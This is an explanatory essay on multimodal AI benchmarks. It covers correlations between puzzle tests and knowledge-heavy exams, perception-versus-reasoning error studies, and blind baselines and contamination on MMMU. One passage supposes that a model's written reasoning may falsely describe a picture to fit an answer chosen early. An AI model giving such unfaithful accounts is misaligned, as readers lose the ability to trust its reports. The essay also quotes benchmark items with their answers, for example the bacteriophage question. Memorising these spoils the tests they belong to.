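VisFactor is a better source of evidence on puzzles, because it consists of tests that psychologists designed to measure distinct abilities in people. Yuan, Liu and colleagues built it from a 1976 kit of 72 short tests (*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, 2025). They removed tests that involve drawing or listening and set aside 45 that a model can take from text alone. The remaining 20 represent ten of the factors that psychologists had identified in people, and include finding a figure hidden in a tangle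 of lines, recognising a rotated card, planning a route on a map and imagining a hole punched through folded paper.

The team made guessing much harder. For example, a model has to answer yes or no to each of five options separately, instead of choosing one, and gets credit only if all five answers are right. A guesser gets all five right once in 32 attempts, compared with once in five when choosing one option. Random guessing would score 2.9% across the whole benchmark.

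The 2026 version of the study covers 39 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best with 55.9%, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 54.0%. Thirty-one university students averaged 78.8% on a sample of the same questions. GPT-5.5 solved 39.6% of the items that involve matching identical pictures, compared with 91.7% for the students.

GPT-5.5 far outscored the students, 96.7% to 51.7%, on one test, in which the solver picks the diagram that shows how several groups of things are related. Yuan and colleagues note that success on this test depends more on knowledge of the things named than on visual reasoning.

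The team then compared VisFactor scores with published scores on 13 other benchmarks. These are the main results:

| Benchmark | Content | Correlation with VisFactor |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | Knowledge-light puzzles | 0.93 |
| MMMU-Pro | College exam questions | 0.81 |
| VisualSphinx | Computer-generated logic puzzles | 0.23 |
| GamiBench | Origami folding | 0.22 |
| OCRBench v2 | Reading text in images | 0.02 |
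| MathVista | Visual mathematics | −0.49 |

The top two rows fit the idea that puzzle tests partly measure something that knowledge-heavy tests don't, but the next two rows are evidence against it. VisFactor correlates highly with a knowledge-heavy college exam and even more highly with another puzzle test. VisualSphinx and GamiBench are also puzzle tests, and GamiBench is about folding paper, which VisFactor tests too. If the idea were right, both should correlate with VisFactor more closely than the college exam does, but their correlations are far lower.

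Yuan and colleagues interpret the low correlations for VisualSphinx and GamiBench as a sign that VisFactor contributes something unique. But if a high correlation with a similar test shows that a benchmark is valid, and a low one shows that it is original, no correlation could count against the benchmark.

A more likely explanation is that each figure comes from a different group of models. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the groups are relatively small, because other papers had tested only certain models. The figure for MathVista almost certainly has this problem. Within a single group of models, the correlations between tests $x$, $y$ and $z$ limit one another, so that $r_{yz}$ has to lie between

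$$r_{xy}\,r_{xz} - \sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{xz}^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad r_{xy}\,r_{xz} + \sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{xz}^2)}$$

VisFactor scores have a correlation of 0.93 with VisualPuzzles scores and −0.49 with MathVista scores. If both figures came from the same models, the correlation between VisualPuzzles and MathVista would have to lie between −0.78 and −0.14. It is 0.71 among the 23 models in Song and colleagues' list that have both scores. The difference between 0.93 and −0.49 therefore probably has more to do with which models had scores than with what the tests measure.

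### The same comparison with the same models

A fairer comparison uses the same models for every pair of tests. Ten models from early 2025 or before have scores on VisFactor, VisualPuzzles and MMMU: GPT-4o, o1, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3.2-90B, Qwen2-VL-72B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

Two of the models have doubtful VisFactor scores. Three of the tests present each question both as a statement and as its negation, so a consistent model must give opposite answers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the same answer every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 80% of cases. Their low scores may therefore have little to do with what they can see, so the last column of the table leaves out both models.

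| Pair of tests | Correlation, ten models | Correlation, eight models |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU and VisualPuzzles | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| VisFactor and VisualPuzzles | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| VisFactor and MMMU | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The two puzzle tests, VisualPuzzles and VisFactor, don't form a group of their own. VisualPuzzles correlates most strongly with MMMU, the knowledge-heavy test, and VisFactor correlates about as well with MMMU as with VisualPuzzles.

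Ten models are too few to settle the question, and all ten scored between 4% and 25% on VisFactor, which leaves little room for differences to show. Still, the one comparison that holds the models constant gives no support for a separate puzzle ability.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.0% on VisFactor and 73.5% on VisualPuzzles. Adding this one newer model raises the correlation between the two tests from 0.71 to 0.88. A few recent models that are much better at both tests could easily account for the published correlation of 0.93.

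Correlations between the 20 tests inside VisFactor avoid this problem because every model took every test. Pairs that measure the same human factor have an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.49 for pairs that measure different factors. So the abilities psychologists found in people also appear to some extent in models, although only 14 of the 190 possible pairs belong to the same factor.

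Yuan and colleagues also subtracted each model's average from its scores to remove differences in overall quality. The average correlation fell to 0.23 for pairs of tests within a factor and to −0.06 for pairs across factors. We would expect a value of about −0.06 if only noise were left, because the subtraction itself makes correlations slightly negative. For 20 unrelated tests with equal spread, it produces a correlation of −1/19, or about −0.05. Overall quality therefore accounts for practically all of the correlation between tests in different factors, but a modest correlation remains within each factor.

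Scores on some individual puzzle tests also correlate with scores on tests of specialist knowledge. In one VisFactor test, the solver has to work out which rule separates groups of abstract figures and then classify new ones. Scores on it correlate at 0.96 with scores on MedXpertQA, the medical benchmark. The group of models may again be small, but a correlation this high would be unlikely if the two kinds of test ranked models very differently.

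### Signs of more than one dimension

Haznitrama and colleagues report the result that looks most like evidence of a separate fluid ability. They gave ten models 140 of Raven's matrices as pictures. Scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, which tests rule-finding in coloured grids, but only at 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro. A test of fluid intelligence should correlate more strongly with other such tests than with everything else, and this one apparently does.

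However, the samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Only six models had ARC-AGI-2 scores, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.87 runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. Even if the other correlation includes all ten models, its interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, which overlaps widely with the first. The models also took the matrices under different conditions. The team switched off reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast, which otherwise used up their output limits, but left it on for the others. When the researchers combined the matrices with their tests of working memory and mental flexibility, the overall score correlated at 0.86 with the standard benchmarks.

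In a much larger set of models, scores on different abilities were less closely correlated among strong models than among weak ones. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used scores from more than 100 vision language models. For MMBench, a general test with many categories of question, the paper reports how similarly the categories rank the models. Most pairs of categories had correlations above 0.6 among the 50 weakest models, but the correlations were noticeably lower among the 50 strongest. The same was true of two other benchmarks, one about science diagrams and one about general image understanding.

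Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak models get better at everything as their basic abilities improve, while strong models already have those basics and differ on harder tasks. This explanation is plausible, but range restriction would produce the same pattern if the top 50 models are closer together in overall quality. The study also compares categories within a benchmark, so it doesn't directly show that MMMU predicts puzzle scores less well among strong models.

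One MMBench category, celebrity recognition, depends more on stored knowledge than most of the others. Among the strong models, its ranking of the models was consistently one of the least similar to those from the other categories. This fits the ResVision scores, in which the tests of stored facts ranked models differently from the puzzle tests.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a benchmark's low correlation with others may come from its mix of questions. They compared four visual mathematics benchmarks across 37 models, and MathVista correlated least with the others. Between 30% and 40% of its questions involve ordinary photographs, charts or scientific figures rather than traditional mathematics. When the team removed the general questions about images, MathVista's correlation with the other benchmarks rose significantly. A benchmark can therefore correlate weakly with similar ones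 even if it measures no ability that they miss.

### A model with four axes

The strongest claim for separate dimensions comes from a statistical model of September 2026. It extends the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch calculates for each AI model from 39 benchmarks. The new version gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one, and its test-takers include people, from average adults to committees of experts. The expected score of test-taker $i$ on benchmark $b$ has the form

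$$\text{expected score} = c_b + (1-c_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{ik} - d_b\right)$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is the test-taker's ability on skill $k$, and $a_{bk}$ is the benchmark's nonnegative loading on that skill. The benchmark has difficulty $d_b$ and chance level $c_b$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

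Suppose a four-option benchmark depends only on the first skill, with a loading of 2 and a difficulty of 1. The expected score is about 80% for a test-taker with an ability of 1 and about 45% for one with an ability of 0. If a benchmark has loadings on several skills, strength in one can make up for weakness in another, because the formula adds them.

One of the four axes, called fluid intelligence, depends mostly on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT. Another represents scientific knowledge and reasoning, and depends on FrontierMath and questions in chemistry, biology and other sciences. The other two cover long autonomous tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores far better than a one-axis version.

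Puzzles and specialist knowledge end up on different axes, but the data are too sparse for this to settle the question. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many different sets of abilities and loadings fit so few scores equally well, and repeated runs of the basic version produced two different sets of axes.

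The researchers therefore added two priors, which are assumptions made before seeing the data that influence the result. They assumed that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, with similar rules for other groups of people. They also assumed that each release in a family of AI models probably improves on the one before. The runs agreed on the axes only when both priors were in place, so the axes depend partly on these assumptions. A version with three axes still gave two different answers.

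Including human test-takers gives an even stronger reason to separate the two kinds of test. People with science or engineering degrees solve about 98% of the ARC-AGI puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, highly educated people from other fields score 22%, slightly below chance. Many AI models do worse than people on the puzzles but better on the science questions, and a single scale of ability can't produce both rankings.

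That is good evidence that AI models and people have different strengths, but much weaker evidence about differences *among* AI models, which determine whether MMMU scores predict puzzle scores. If all models were strong on science and weak on puzzles to the same degree, including people in the analysis would still produce separate axes, but the models' scores on one kind of test would predict their ranking on the other well. A version fitted without people would be more informative.

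On the fluid axis, the best AI models rank above average adults but below domain experts. A further weakness of the comparison with experts is that the human data contain no domain-expert scores on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT. The experts' position depends heavily on the assumption that they are at least as good as skilled generalists. Four of the ten runs also place the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models rank below the average adult. The axis is also not purely visual, because models usually receive the ARC puzzles as text.

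### Why everything may improve at once

A general factor in the scores can have more than one cause. Epoch describes two extremes in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so any developer who improves it gets a model that is better on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all.

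Four invented models show how this can happen:

| Model | Year | Knowledge-heavy test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 50% | 34% |
| B | 2024 | 54% | 30% |
| C | 2026 | 80% | 64% |
| D | 2026 | 84% | 60% |

Across all four models, the correlation between exam and puzzle scores is 0.97. Within each year, however, the model with the better exam score has the worse puzzle score. The overall correlation is high only because both kinds of score rose between 2024 and 2026, possibly for unrelated reasons.

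Epoch warns that its own correlations may have this problem. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover a shorter period.

Size has a similar effect. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in text-only studies is often a proxy for model size, and he found that it disappears when the analysis accounts for size separately. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Cartography*, a study of more than 4,000 text models, that many entries on public leaderboards are variants of a few original models, so they are no more independent than the Qwen and LLaVA models in Song and colleagues' list.

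Epoch sees its "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which no single ability determines all the scores. Anthropic concentrated on programming and on tasks that models do on their own, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability did determine all the scores, the work on programming should have helped with mathematics too.

VisFactor scores are another hint that improving at puzzles may take separate work. The best scores stayed below about 31% until late 2025, then rose above 40% with Gemini 3 and above 50% in 2026. Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise to developers paying more attention to basic visual skills, but they didn't test that explanation, and the newer models are also better at many other things. The experiment with resized images and a zoom tool also fits this idea, since those changes helped far more on BabyVision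 than on MMMU.

Neither extreme is likely to be entirely right. Better image reading, for instance, should help with both X-rays and mazes, while practice at folding puzzles may not help with medical questions. How much each cause contributes matters to anyone who uses MMMU to choose a model. If a shared ability produces the correlation, the correlation should hold for future models. If it exists because developers have been working on both kinds of task, a developer who concentrates on exam questions could raise a model's MMMU score without making it any better at puzzles, and the correlation among earlier models would not reveal this.

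## Do models fail puzzles because they misread the picture or because they reason badly?

Models do both, but misreading the picture is probably the more common first failure. Scores often rise a lot when researchers add an accurate description of the image. One published figure attributes only 1% of failures to reasoning errors alone, but it greatly understates how often the reasoning also goes wrong.

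The distinction matters because small errors of perception can produce a low score without any weakness in reasoning. Suppose that a four-option puzzle contains eight figures, that a model reads each figure correctly 90% of the time, and that a single misreading spoils the puzzle. If the model reasons perfectly and guesses at random whenever it has misread something, its expected score is

$$0.9^8 + \frac{1-0.9^8}{4} \approx 57\%$$

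If the model reads each figure correctly 95% of the time, its expected score rises to 75%, although its reasoning hasn't changed. A low puzzle score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model reasons badly.

### Adding help one step at a time

The standard diagnosis divides a puzzle into three stages. Perception is working out what the picture contains, induction is finding the rule, and deduction is applying the rule to the missing part. Chia, Toh and colleagues (2024), in *PUZZLEVQA*, used this method on computer-generated puzzles about colours, numbers, shapes and sizes. One of the 2,000 puzzles shows a hexagon divided into six coloured parts, with a question mark in place of one colour. The team gave the models more and more help:

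1. At first, the model gets only the picture, the question and the answer options.
2. The team adds a correct description. Going anticlockwise, the parts are green, orange, unknown, green, orange and blue.
3. The team adds the rule, which is that opposite parts have the same colour.
4. The team adds the deduction up to the last word: the missing part is opposite a blue part, so its colour should be...

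The method attributes each gain in score to the stage that the new text replaces. For example, if a hypothetical model scored 45% from the picture, 65% with the description and 95% with the rule, the method would attribute 20 percentage points of the gain to perception and 30 to induction.

GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved almost all the puzzles once they had both the description and the rule. Chia and colleagues concluded that these two models' main weaknesses were perception and induction. Two weaker models, Gemini Pro and LLaVA-13B, improved most when they also had the deduction, so they had trouble even applying a rule they had been given.

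These models are old, and they scored far below people. On the same sample of puzzles, 23 university students averaged 91.6% and GPT-4V scored 47.5%. In the full test, GPT-4V solved 67.5% of the puzzles about numbers but only 35.0% of those about size, where chance is 33.3%.

At least one of GPT-4V's mistakes was clearly a reasoning error. Given a three-by-three grid of circles with one missing, GPT-4V described the top row as large, small, large, and then proposed that every row contains one circle of each size. That rule contradicts the model's own description, so the reasoning was wrong whether or not the description was right.

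Chia and colleagues call the scores with help an "optimistic upper bound". The order of the help also affects the result. The team always gave the description before the rule, but a rule can help with reading the picture, since someone who knows that opposite parts match knows where to look. If the rule had come first, it might have prevented some of the misreadings, and more of the gain would have counted as induction.

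### Describing each image separately

In a later experiment, Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, 2025) used a stricter form of description on three knowledge-light tests. Mini-ARC has small versions of the ARC grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver identifies the concept shared by a set of line drawings. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects make a board light up.

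The models first tried to solve each puzzle from the images alone. In a second condition, a model described each image before trying to solve the puzzle with both the images and the descriptions. It saw only one image at a time while describing them, so it couldn't compare images and give away the rule in its descriptions.

| Test | Model | Images only | Images and the model's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
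| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

The gains were 11 to 13 points on all three tests. The ACRE score rose much more, to 82.5%, when GPT-4o described the images and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning. GPT-4o alone scored 93.0%, so most of the gap between the two models on this test came from reading the images.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles and attributed each error to the earliest step that went wrong. They put the share of perception errors at about 80%, though their counts for the images-only condition give 86% (103 of 120).

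With the descriptions, the models made 62 perception errors and 34 reasoning errors on the same number of puzzles. Reasoning errors doubled from 17 because a puzzle that a model both misreads and reasons badly about is labelled only as a perception error. Once the model reads the picture correctly, its reasoning error is counted. Perception errors fell by 41 but correct answers rose by only 24, so better perception solved many of these puzzles but far from all of them.

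Other studies of abstract puzzles support the same conclusion. GPT-5 did much better on Malagurski Törtei and colleagues' grids of photographs when they were presented as text, and *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that simply showing ARC grids as images lowers scores compared with text. People, by contrast, find an ARC puzzle far harder as rows of digits than in colour. *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (2025) summarizes the main finding from VisuRiddles, Yan and colleagues' benchmark for abstract visual reasoning, as a bottleneck in fine-grained perception.

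Text versions of puzzles usually give the model an accurate description of the picture. *I-RAVEN-X* (2025), a text benchmark modelled on Raven's matrices, instead simulates uncertainty about what the picture contains. It can therefore test whether a model still reasons well when its information is unreliable, as it would be if the model had perceived an image poorly.

### Separate questions for perception and reasoning

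In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) wrote additional questions for each puzzle so they didn't have to rely on a model's account of its own reasoning. Their benchmark has 1,000 abstract puzzles and 500 with natural images, such as pictures of everyday objects. Both sets cover the same five types, including sequences, matrices and finding the odd one out.

The 13 models that worked without image tools averaged 25.8% on the abstract puzzles, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On the natural images they averaged 39.3%, compared with about 27% from guessing. People scored 90.4% on the abstract puzzles and 98.2% on the natural images.

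The additional questions test either perception or reasoning. A perception question asks for one fact about the image, such as the number of red circles. A reasoning question has no image. It gives the necessary facts and the rule in words, for example that each element rotates 45 degrees clockwise, and asks what comes next. The team used both kinds to sort the failures of five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

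| What the model got wrong, besides the puzzle | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| At least one perception question, but not the reasoning question | 56% |
| At least one perception question and the reasoning question | 43% |
| Only the reasoning question | 1% |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that models face "an almost entirely perceptual bottleneck". They suggest that the 43% are mostly perception errors that then caused reasoning errors. But the reasoning question has no picture, so misreading a picture can't cause a wrong answer to it. By the study's measure, the models failed at text-only reasoning in about 44% of cases.

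The 1% is so low mainly because the models hardly ever passed all the perception questions. A puzzle can have several, and a single wrong answer counts as a perception failure. With three questions and a 50% chance of failing each, a model would fail at least one 87.5% of the time, however well it reasoned. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of 55 failures per model, in which case the 1% represents about three failures out of 275.

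The 56% may also be too high, because the reasoning question states the rule and so tests only deduction. A model that misread one shape and would not have found the rule either still counts as failing through perception alone. The three categories also leave out models that can read the picture and apply the rule but can't do both together. A benchmark called MathLens treats combining the two as a separate ability.

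On average, the five models failed 74% of the perception questions about counting, 58% of those about position and 31% of those about colour. The puzzles require many such judgments, so even a model that reasoned perfectly would score badly with error rates this high.

OpenAI's o3, which could crop, enlarge and rotate the images and run short programs, scored 50.2% on the abstract puzzles and 85.0% on the natural ones. These results fit the idea that models fail because they misread the picture, but o3 was compared with other models rather than with o3 without its tools, so part of its lead may come from better reasoning.

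### Simple questions about crowded pictures

*The Percept-V Challenge* (Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify what is in a picture, with most of the reasoning removed. Its 6,000 generated images of simple shapes cover 30 tasks, such as counting circles, listing colours and matching an object to its shadow. A few tasks, including mazes, still need some reasoning.

The current version of Percept-V covers eight models. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, did best with 66.9%, followed by GPT-5-mini with 55.2%. GPT-4o scored 31.7%. On a sample of the questions, 16 college students scored more than 26 points higher than the best model. Percept-V shows that models can do badly when there is very little to reason about, though it doesn't sort puzzle failures into perception and reasoning errors.

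The averages combine very different scores on individual tasks. Gemma correctly answered every question about counting circles, but only 5.5% of the questions about which colours an image contains. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the models confuse similar colours, such as turquoise and blue. On the colour questions in the human study, people scored 90% and the best model scored 6.7%.

Every model's accuracy falls as the pictures become more crowded, but this could happen even if the model sees each object just as well. Thirteen of the tasks require a list or set of items, and presumably one wrong item makes the whole answer wrong. A model that reads each object correctly 95% of the time would get 77% of five-item lists right but only 36% of 20-item lists. The same applies to puzzles whose solution depends on every figure.

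Low resolution doesn't explain the errors, because the images contained enough detail and the models failed to extract it. Doubling the width and height of the images raised GPT-5-mini's average score across skills by less than a point, while halving them lowered it by 14 points.

### Pictures that have names

An experiment with VisFactor suggests that some of models' apparent visual skill is knowledge of named things. In the picture-number test, the solver studies pictures paired with numbers, then gives the number for one of the pictures. This tests memory in people, but a model has all the pairs in its input and only has to find the right picture again. Most leading models score 100% on the original test, which has 21 pairs.

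VisFactor tests the suspicion that models turn each picture into a word, such as "chair" or "fish", and match the word to the number. It replaces the pictures with patterns of lines on a three-by-three grid, which have no obvious names, and also varies the number of pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Pairs | GPT-4.1, pictures | GPT-4.1, lines | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pictures | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lines | Qwen-VL-Max, pictures | Qwen-VL-Max, lines |
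|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5 | 78.6 | 97.6 | 73.8 | 97.6 | 83.3 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 57.1 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 88.1 | 47.6 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 52.4 | 85.7 | 38.1 | 90.5 | 2.4 |
| 80 | 92.9 | 33.3 | 85.7 | 9.5 | 73.8 | 7.1 |

All three models get much worse as the number of pairs grows when the pairs use line patterns, but the number makes little consistent difference with nameable pictures. At 40 pairs, Qwen-VL-Max scores 90.5% with pictures and 2.4% with lines, about what it would get by choosing one of the 40 numbers at random. These scores are consistent with 42 questions per condition, which would mean 38 correct answers with pictures and one with lines.

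The team tested whether the line patterns were hard only because the models had rarely seen anything like them. The models' accuracy stayed high on generated pictures of unusual but nameable scenes, such as a horse on the moon.

A second alternative, that the models struggle because line patterns look more alike than a chair and a fish do, is harder to rule out. Telling such patterns apart takes sharper vision, whether or not they have names. In another version with 20 pairs, which used a different set of abstract figures, Claude and Qwen-VL-Max again did much worse than with ordinary pictures, but GPT-4.1 scored 81.0%, almost the same as its 83.3% with pictures. So a lack of everyday names doesn't always cause a large drop. GPT-4.1 may have been able to describe those figures well enough in words, or they may have been easier to distinguish.

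If names do help this much, they could partly explain the gap between the two kinds of benchmark. An exam picture often shows things with names, such as a thigh bone or a supply curve, and a model that recognises them can use what it has learned about them. A puzzle may instead depend on the exact difference between two arrangements of lines. A model could therefore do well on MMMU and badly on puzzles even if it reasons just as well on the puzzles. The higher VRIQ scores on natural images fit this idea, although people also found those puzzles easier.

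### What a description gives away

Replacing a picture with text can remove other work besides reading the picture. In VisFactor's copying test, for example, the solver sees a path made of straight segments, traces the same path on a grid from a marked starting point and gives the position where it ends. GPT-4o scored 6.2% from the images and 100% when the text gave the starting position and the direction of each segment.

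The 94-point gain combines the benefit of perfect perception with that of a much easier problem, because the text also turns a spatial task into addition. Starting at (2, 3), moves of (−1, 0) and (0, −2) lead to (1, 1), which can be worked out without imagining a path.

Descriptions also select which details the solver gets. The description of the hexagon lists only the colours in order, so the solver no longer has to discover that colour matters, which is part of induction. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by having a model describe each image separately, but their prompts still directed it to features that people find natural, such as objects and their colours. Descriptions can also omit details the solver needs, which would make perception look less important than it is. VisFactor points out that the exact positions of holes in folded paper are hard to put into words.

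*Lost in Perception* (2026), a study of physics and geometry questions, uses several kinds of caption to separate these effects. It compares scores from the image with scores from a correct caption and calls the difference the "total perception burden". It also tests captions written with the question in mind. If those work better than general captions, part of the difficulty is knowing what to look for.

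Zhan and colleagues resized images to suit the detail in them, without adding a description, and four models gained 15 to 24 points on BabyVision. Because only the images changed, differences in wording can't explain the gains. This is some of the strongest evidence that perception holds models back on puzzles, and it comes from models released much more recently than GPT-4o.

### Whose error is it?

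The studies that sort errors by reading a model's chain of thought have a further weakness, because the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model that settles on an option early could then describe the picture falsely in a way that fits that option, and a reader would mistake the false description for a misreading.

The labels also depend on the rules for assigning them. Wang and colleagues count only the earliest error, while *Lost in Perception* allows several labels for a single wrong answer. These differences may also explain the conflicting error breakdowns for VisualPuzzles. Giving models help and measuring the change in their scores is more reliable than labelling errors, even though the help may reveal too much.

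Models also misread images on tests other than puzzles. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista to misreading the image, and experts attributed 35% of GPT-4V's errors on MMMU to the same cause. Accurate reading is therefore a plausible reason why scores on the two kinds of test rise together. But the resizing and zoom tool that helped greatly on BabyVision barely changed MMMU scores, so seeing the image more clearly seems to matter much less on MMMU, at least for recent models.

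## How much of a knowledge-heavy score depends on looking at the picture?

Current models get about half of MMMU's questions right without seeing the pictures. Random guessing would get about a quarter right, so the remaining correct answers come from knowledge, clues in the wording or memory of the questions. Seeing the pictures still raises scores a lot, and removing the questions that models can answer without pictures has mostly not changed how the models rank.

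A blind baseline is the score a model gets when researchers withhold the image. It matters for predicting puzzle scores because models can rarely solve a puzzle without its picture. If MMMU scores came mainly from the question text, they could predict puzzle scores only through a model's language abilities.

### Three ways to skip the picture

One MMMU question shows a figure of a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) attacking a cell, with the letters A to E marking five stages. The solver has to name the stages and can choose from four answers:

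| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attachment | Penetration | Biosynthesis | Maturation | Lysis |
| 2 | Penetration | Attachment | Biosynthesis | Maturation | Lysis |
| 3 | Biosynthesis | Penetration | Attachment | Maturation | Lysis |
| 4 | Attachment | Maturation | Biosynthesis | Penetration | Lysis |

A model is meant to look at the drawing beside each letter, work out what the virus is doing and match it to a name. It can also get the right answer, number 1, in three other ways.

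A model can recall the textbook order of a viral infection: the virus attaches, injects its genetic material, makes the cell produce virus parts, assembles them and bursts the cell. The model then only has to assume that the letters follow the same order. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a text-only model, wrote that it couldn't see the image and then chose the right answer from the standard steps.

A model can eliminate answers that make no sense without looking at the picture. In a question about viral infection, for example, answers 2 and 3 are wrong because a virus can't enter a cell before attaching to it, and answer 4 is wrong because the virus can't assemble parts that the cell hasn't made yet. Elimination may be common on MMMU, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually started from the options.

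The model may also have seen the question before. MMMU's questions come from existing sources, and the benchmark has been public since 2023. If the training data contained this question and its answer, which researchers call contamination, a model could reproduce the answer without using any biology.

Changing the item can reveal how a model reached a correct answer. If the letters A and B in the figure were swapped, answer 2 would be correct. A model using recall, elimination or memory would still choose answer 1, and only a model that looked at the figure would be right. Reordering the four answers would identify a model that had memorised "the first one", but not one that answered from knowledge of biology. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish test for vision language models, includes a control that withholds the question instead of the image. A model that still does well must be getting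 help from the answer options or the picture alone.

### The first blind baselines

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested models on several benchmarks with and without images. The table gives some of its results in percent.

| Model | MMMU, no image | MMMU, image | MathVista, no image | MathVista, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 45.1 | 53.6 | 25.4 | 44.7 |
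| Gemini Pro Vision | 39.4 | 44.4 | 24.5 | 36.0 |
| InternVL-Chat-v1.2 | 41.7 | 49.1 | 24.0 | 47.7 |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | 43.6 | 44.8 | 28.4 | 38.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.9 | 34.4 | 20.3 | 23.6 |
| Random guessing | 22.1 | 22.1 | 17.9 | 17.9 |

The pictures added only 8.5 points to GPT-4V's score on MMMU, compared with 19.3 on MathVista.

The study also compared each model's blind score with that of the text-only language model it was built on, to estimate contamination. Sphinx-X-MoE beat its language model by 17.9 points on MMMU without seeing any images, which the study took as a sign that test questions had leaked into its image training. That gap probably overstates the contamination, because the language model scored 25.7% with no examples in the prompt but 35.1% with two, which reduce refusals and badly formatted answers. Using the higher score cuts the gap to 8.5 points, and the same change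 cuts Monkey-Chat's gap from 12.6 points to 1.8. Training on similar exam questions could also raise a blind score without any leak.

The same team then built MMStar, a benchmark whose questions require the image. They started with 22,401 existing questions and removed those that more than two of eight language models could answer from the text alone. Three experts helped select 1,500 of the rest. The best of 22 text-only models scored 26.4% on MMStar, barely above the 24.6% expected from guessing, while GPT-4V scored 57.1% with high-resolution images.

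In *Cambrian-1*, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained 23 models by the same procedure but with different vision encoders, the component that turns an image into numbers for the language model. On MMMU, MathVista and two other benchmarks, withholding the images lowered the average score by less than 5 points. The gap may be this small because the questions don't need the picture or because the models can't use it. GPT-4V's large gain on MathVista suggests that the second explanation matters there.

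Across these 23 models, MMMU scores were largely uncorrelated with scores on other benchmarks. The much higher correlation of 0.89 between MMMU and VisualPuzzles came from a different set of models. If MMMU scores depend mostly on the language model, changing only the vision encoder would produce few real differences in them. MMMU may therefore be a poor guide for choosing between models that differ mainly in how well they process images.

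### How MMMU-Pro made shortcuts harder

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, revised MMMU in three steps:

1. Four text-only models tried every question ten times without the image. The team counted a question as answerable by a model that got it right more than five times, and dropped every question that at least three of the four could answer. It then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 from each subject.
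2. Experts raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o proposed new wrong options, Claude 3.5 filtered them and people checked them twice. The experts also discarded 70 questions with no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.
3. Annotators made a second version of each question by taking a screenshot or photo of it on a display. In this version, the model gets no separate text and has to read everything from the image.

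The official score is the average of the ten-option version and the screenshot version. For the models tested in 2024, it was 16.8 to 26.9 points lower than the MMMU score.

| Model | MMMU | Filtered, four options | Filtered, ten options | Screenshot or photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
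| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 14.1 |
| Random guessing | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |

Filtering out the text-answerable questions cost GPT-4o only 4.4 points, while the extra options cost it another 10.7. Fewer lucky guesses explain about half of that second drop. If GPT-4o truly solved a share $s$ of the four-option questions and guessed on the rest, then

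$$s + 0.249\,(1-s) = 0.647, \quad\text{so}\quad s \approx 0.53$$

With ten options, the same model should score about 59% (0.53 + 0.128 × 0.47). It scored 54%, so the new options must also have led it to wrong answers on some questions it had previously got right by elimination or by picking the closest match.

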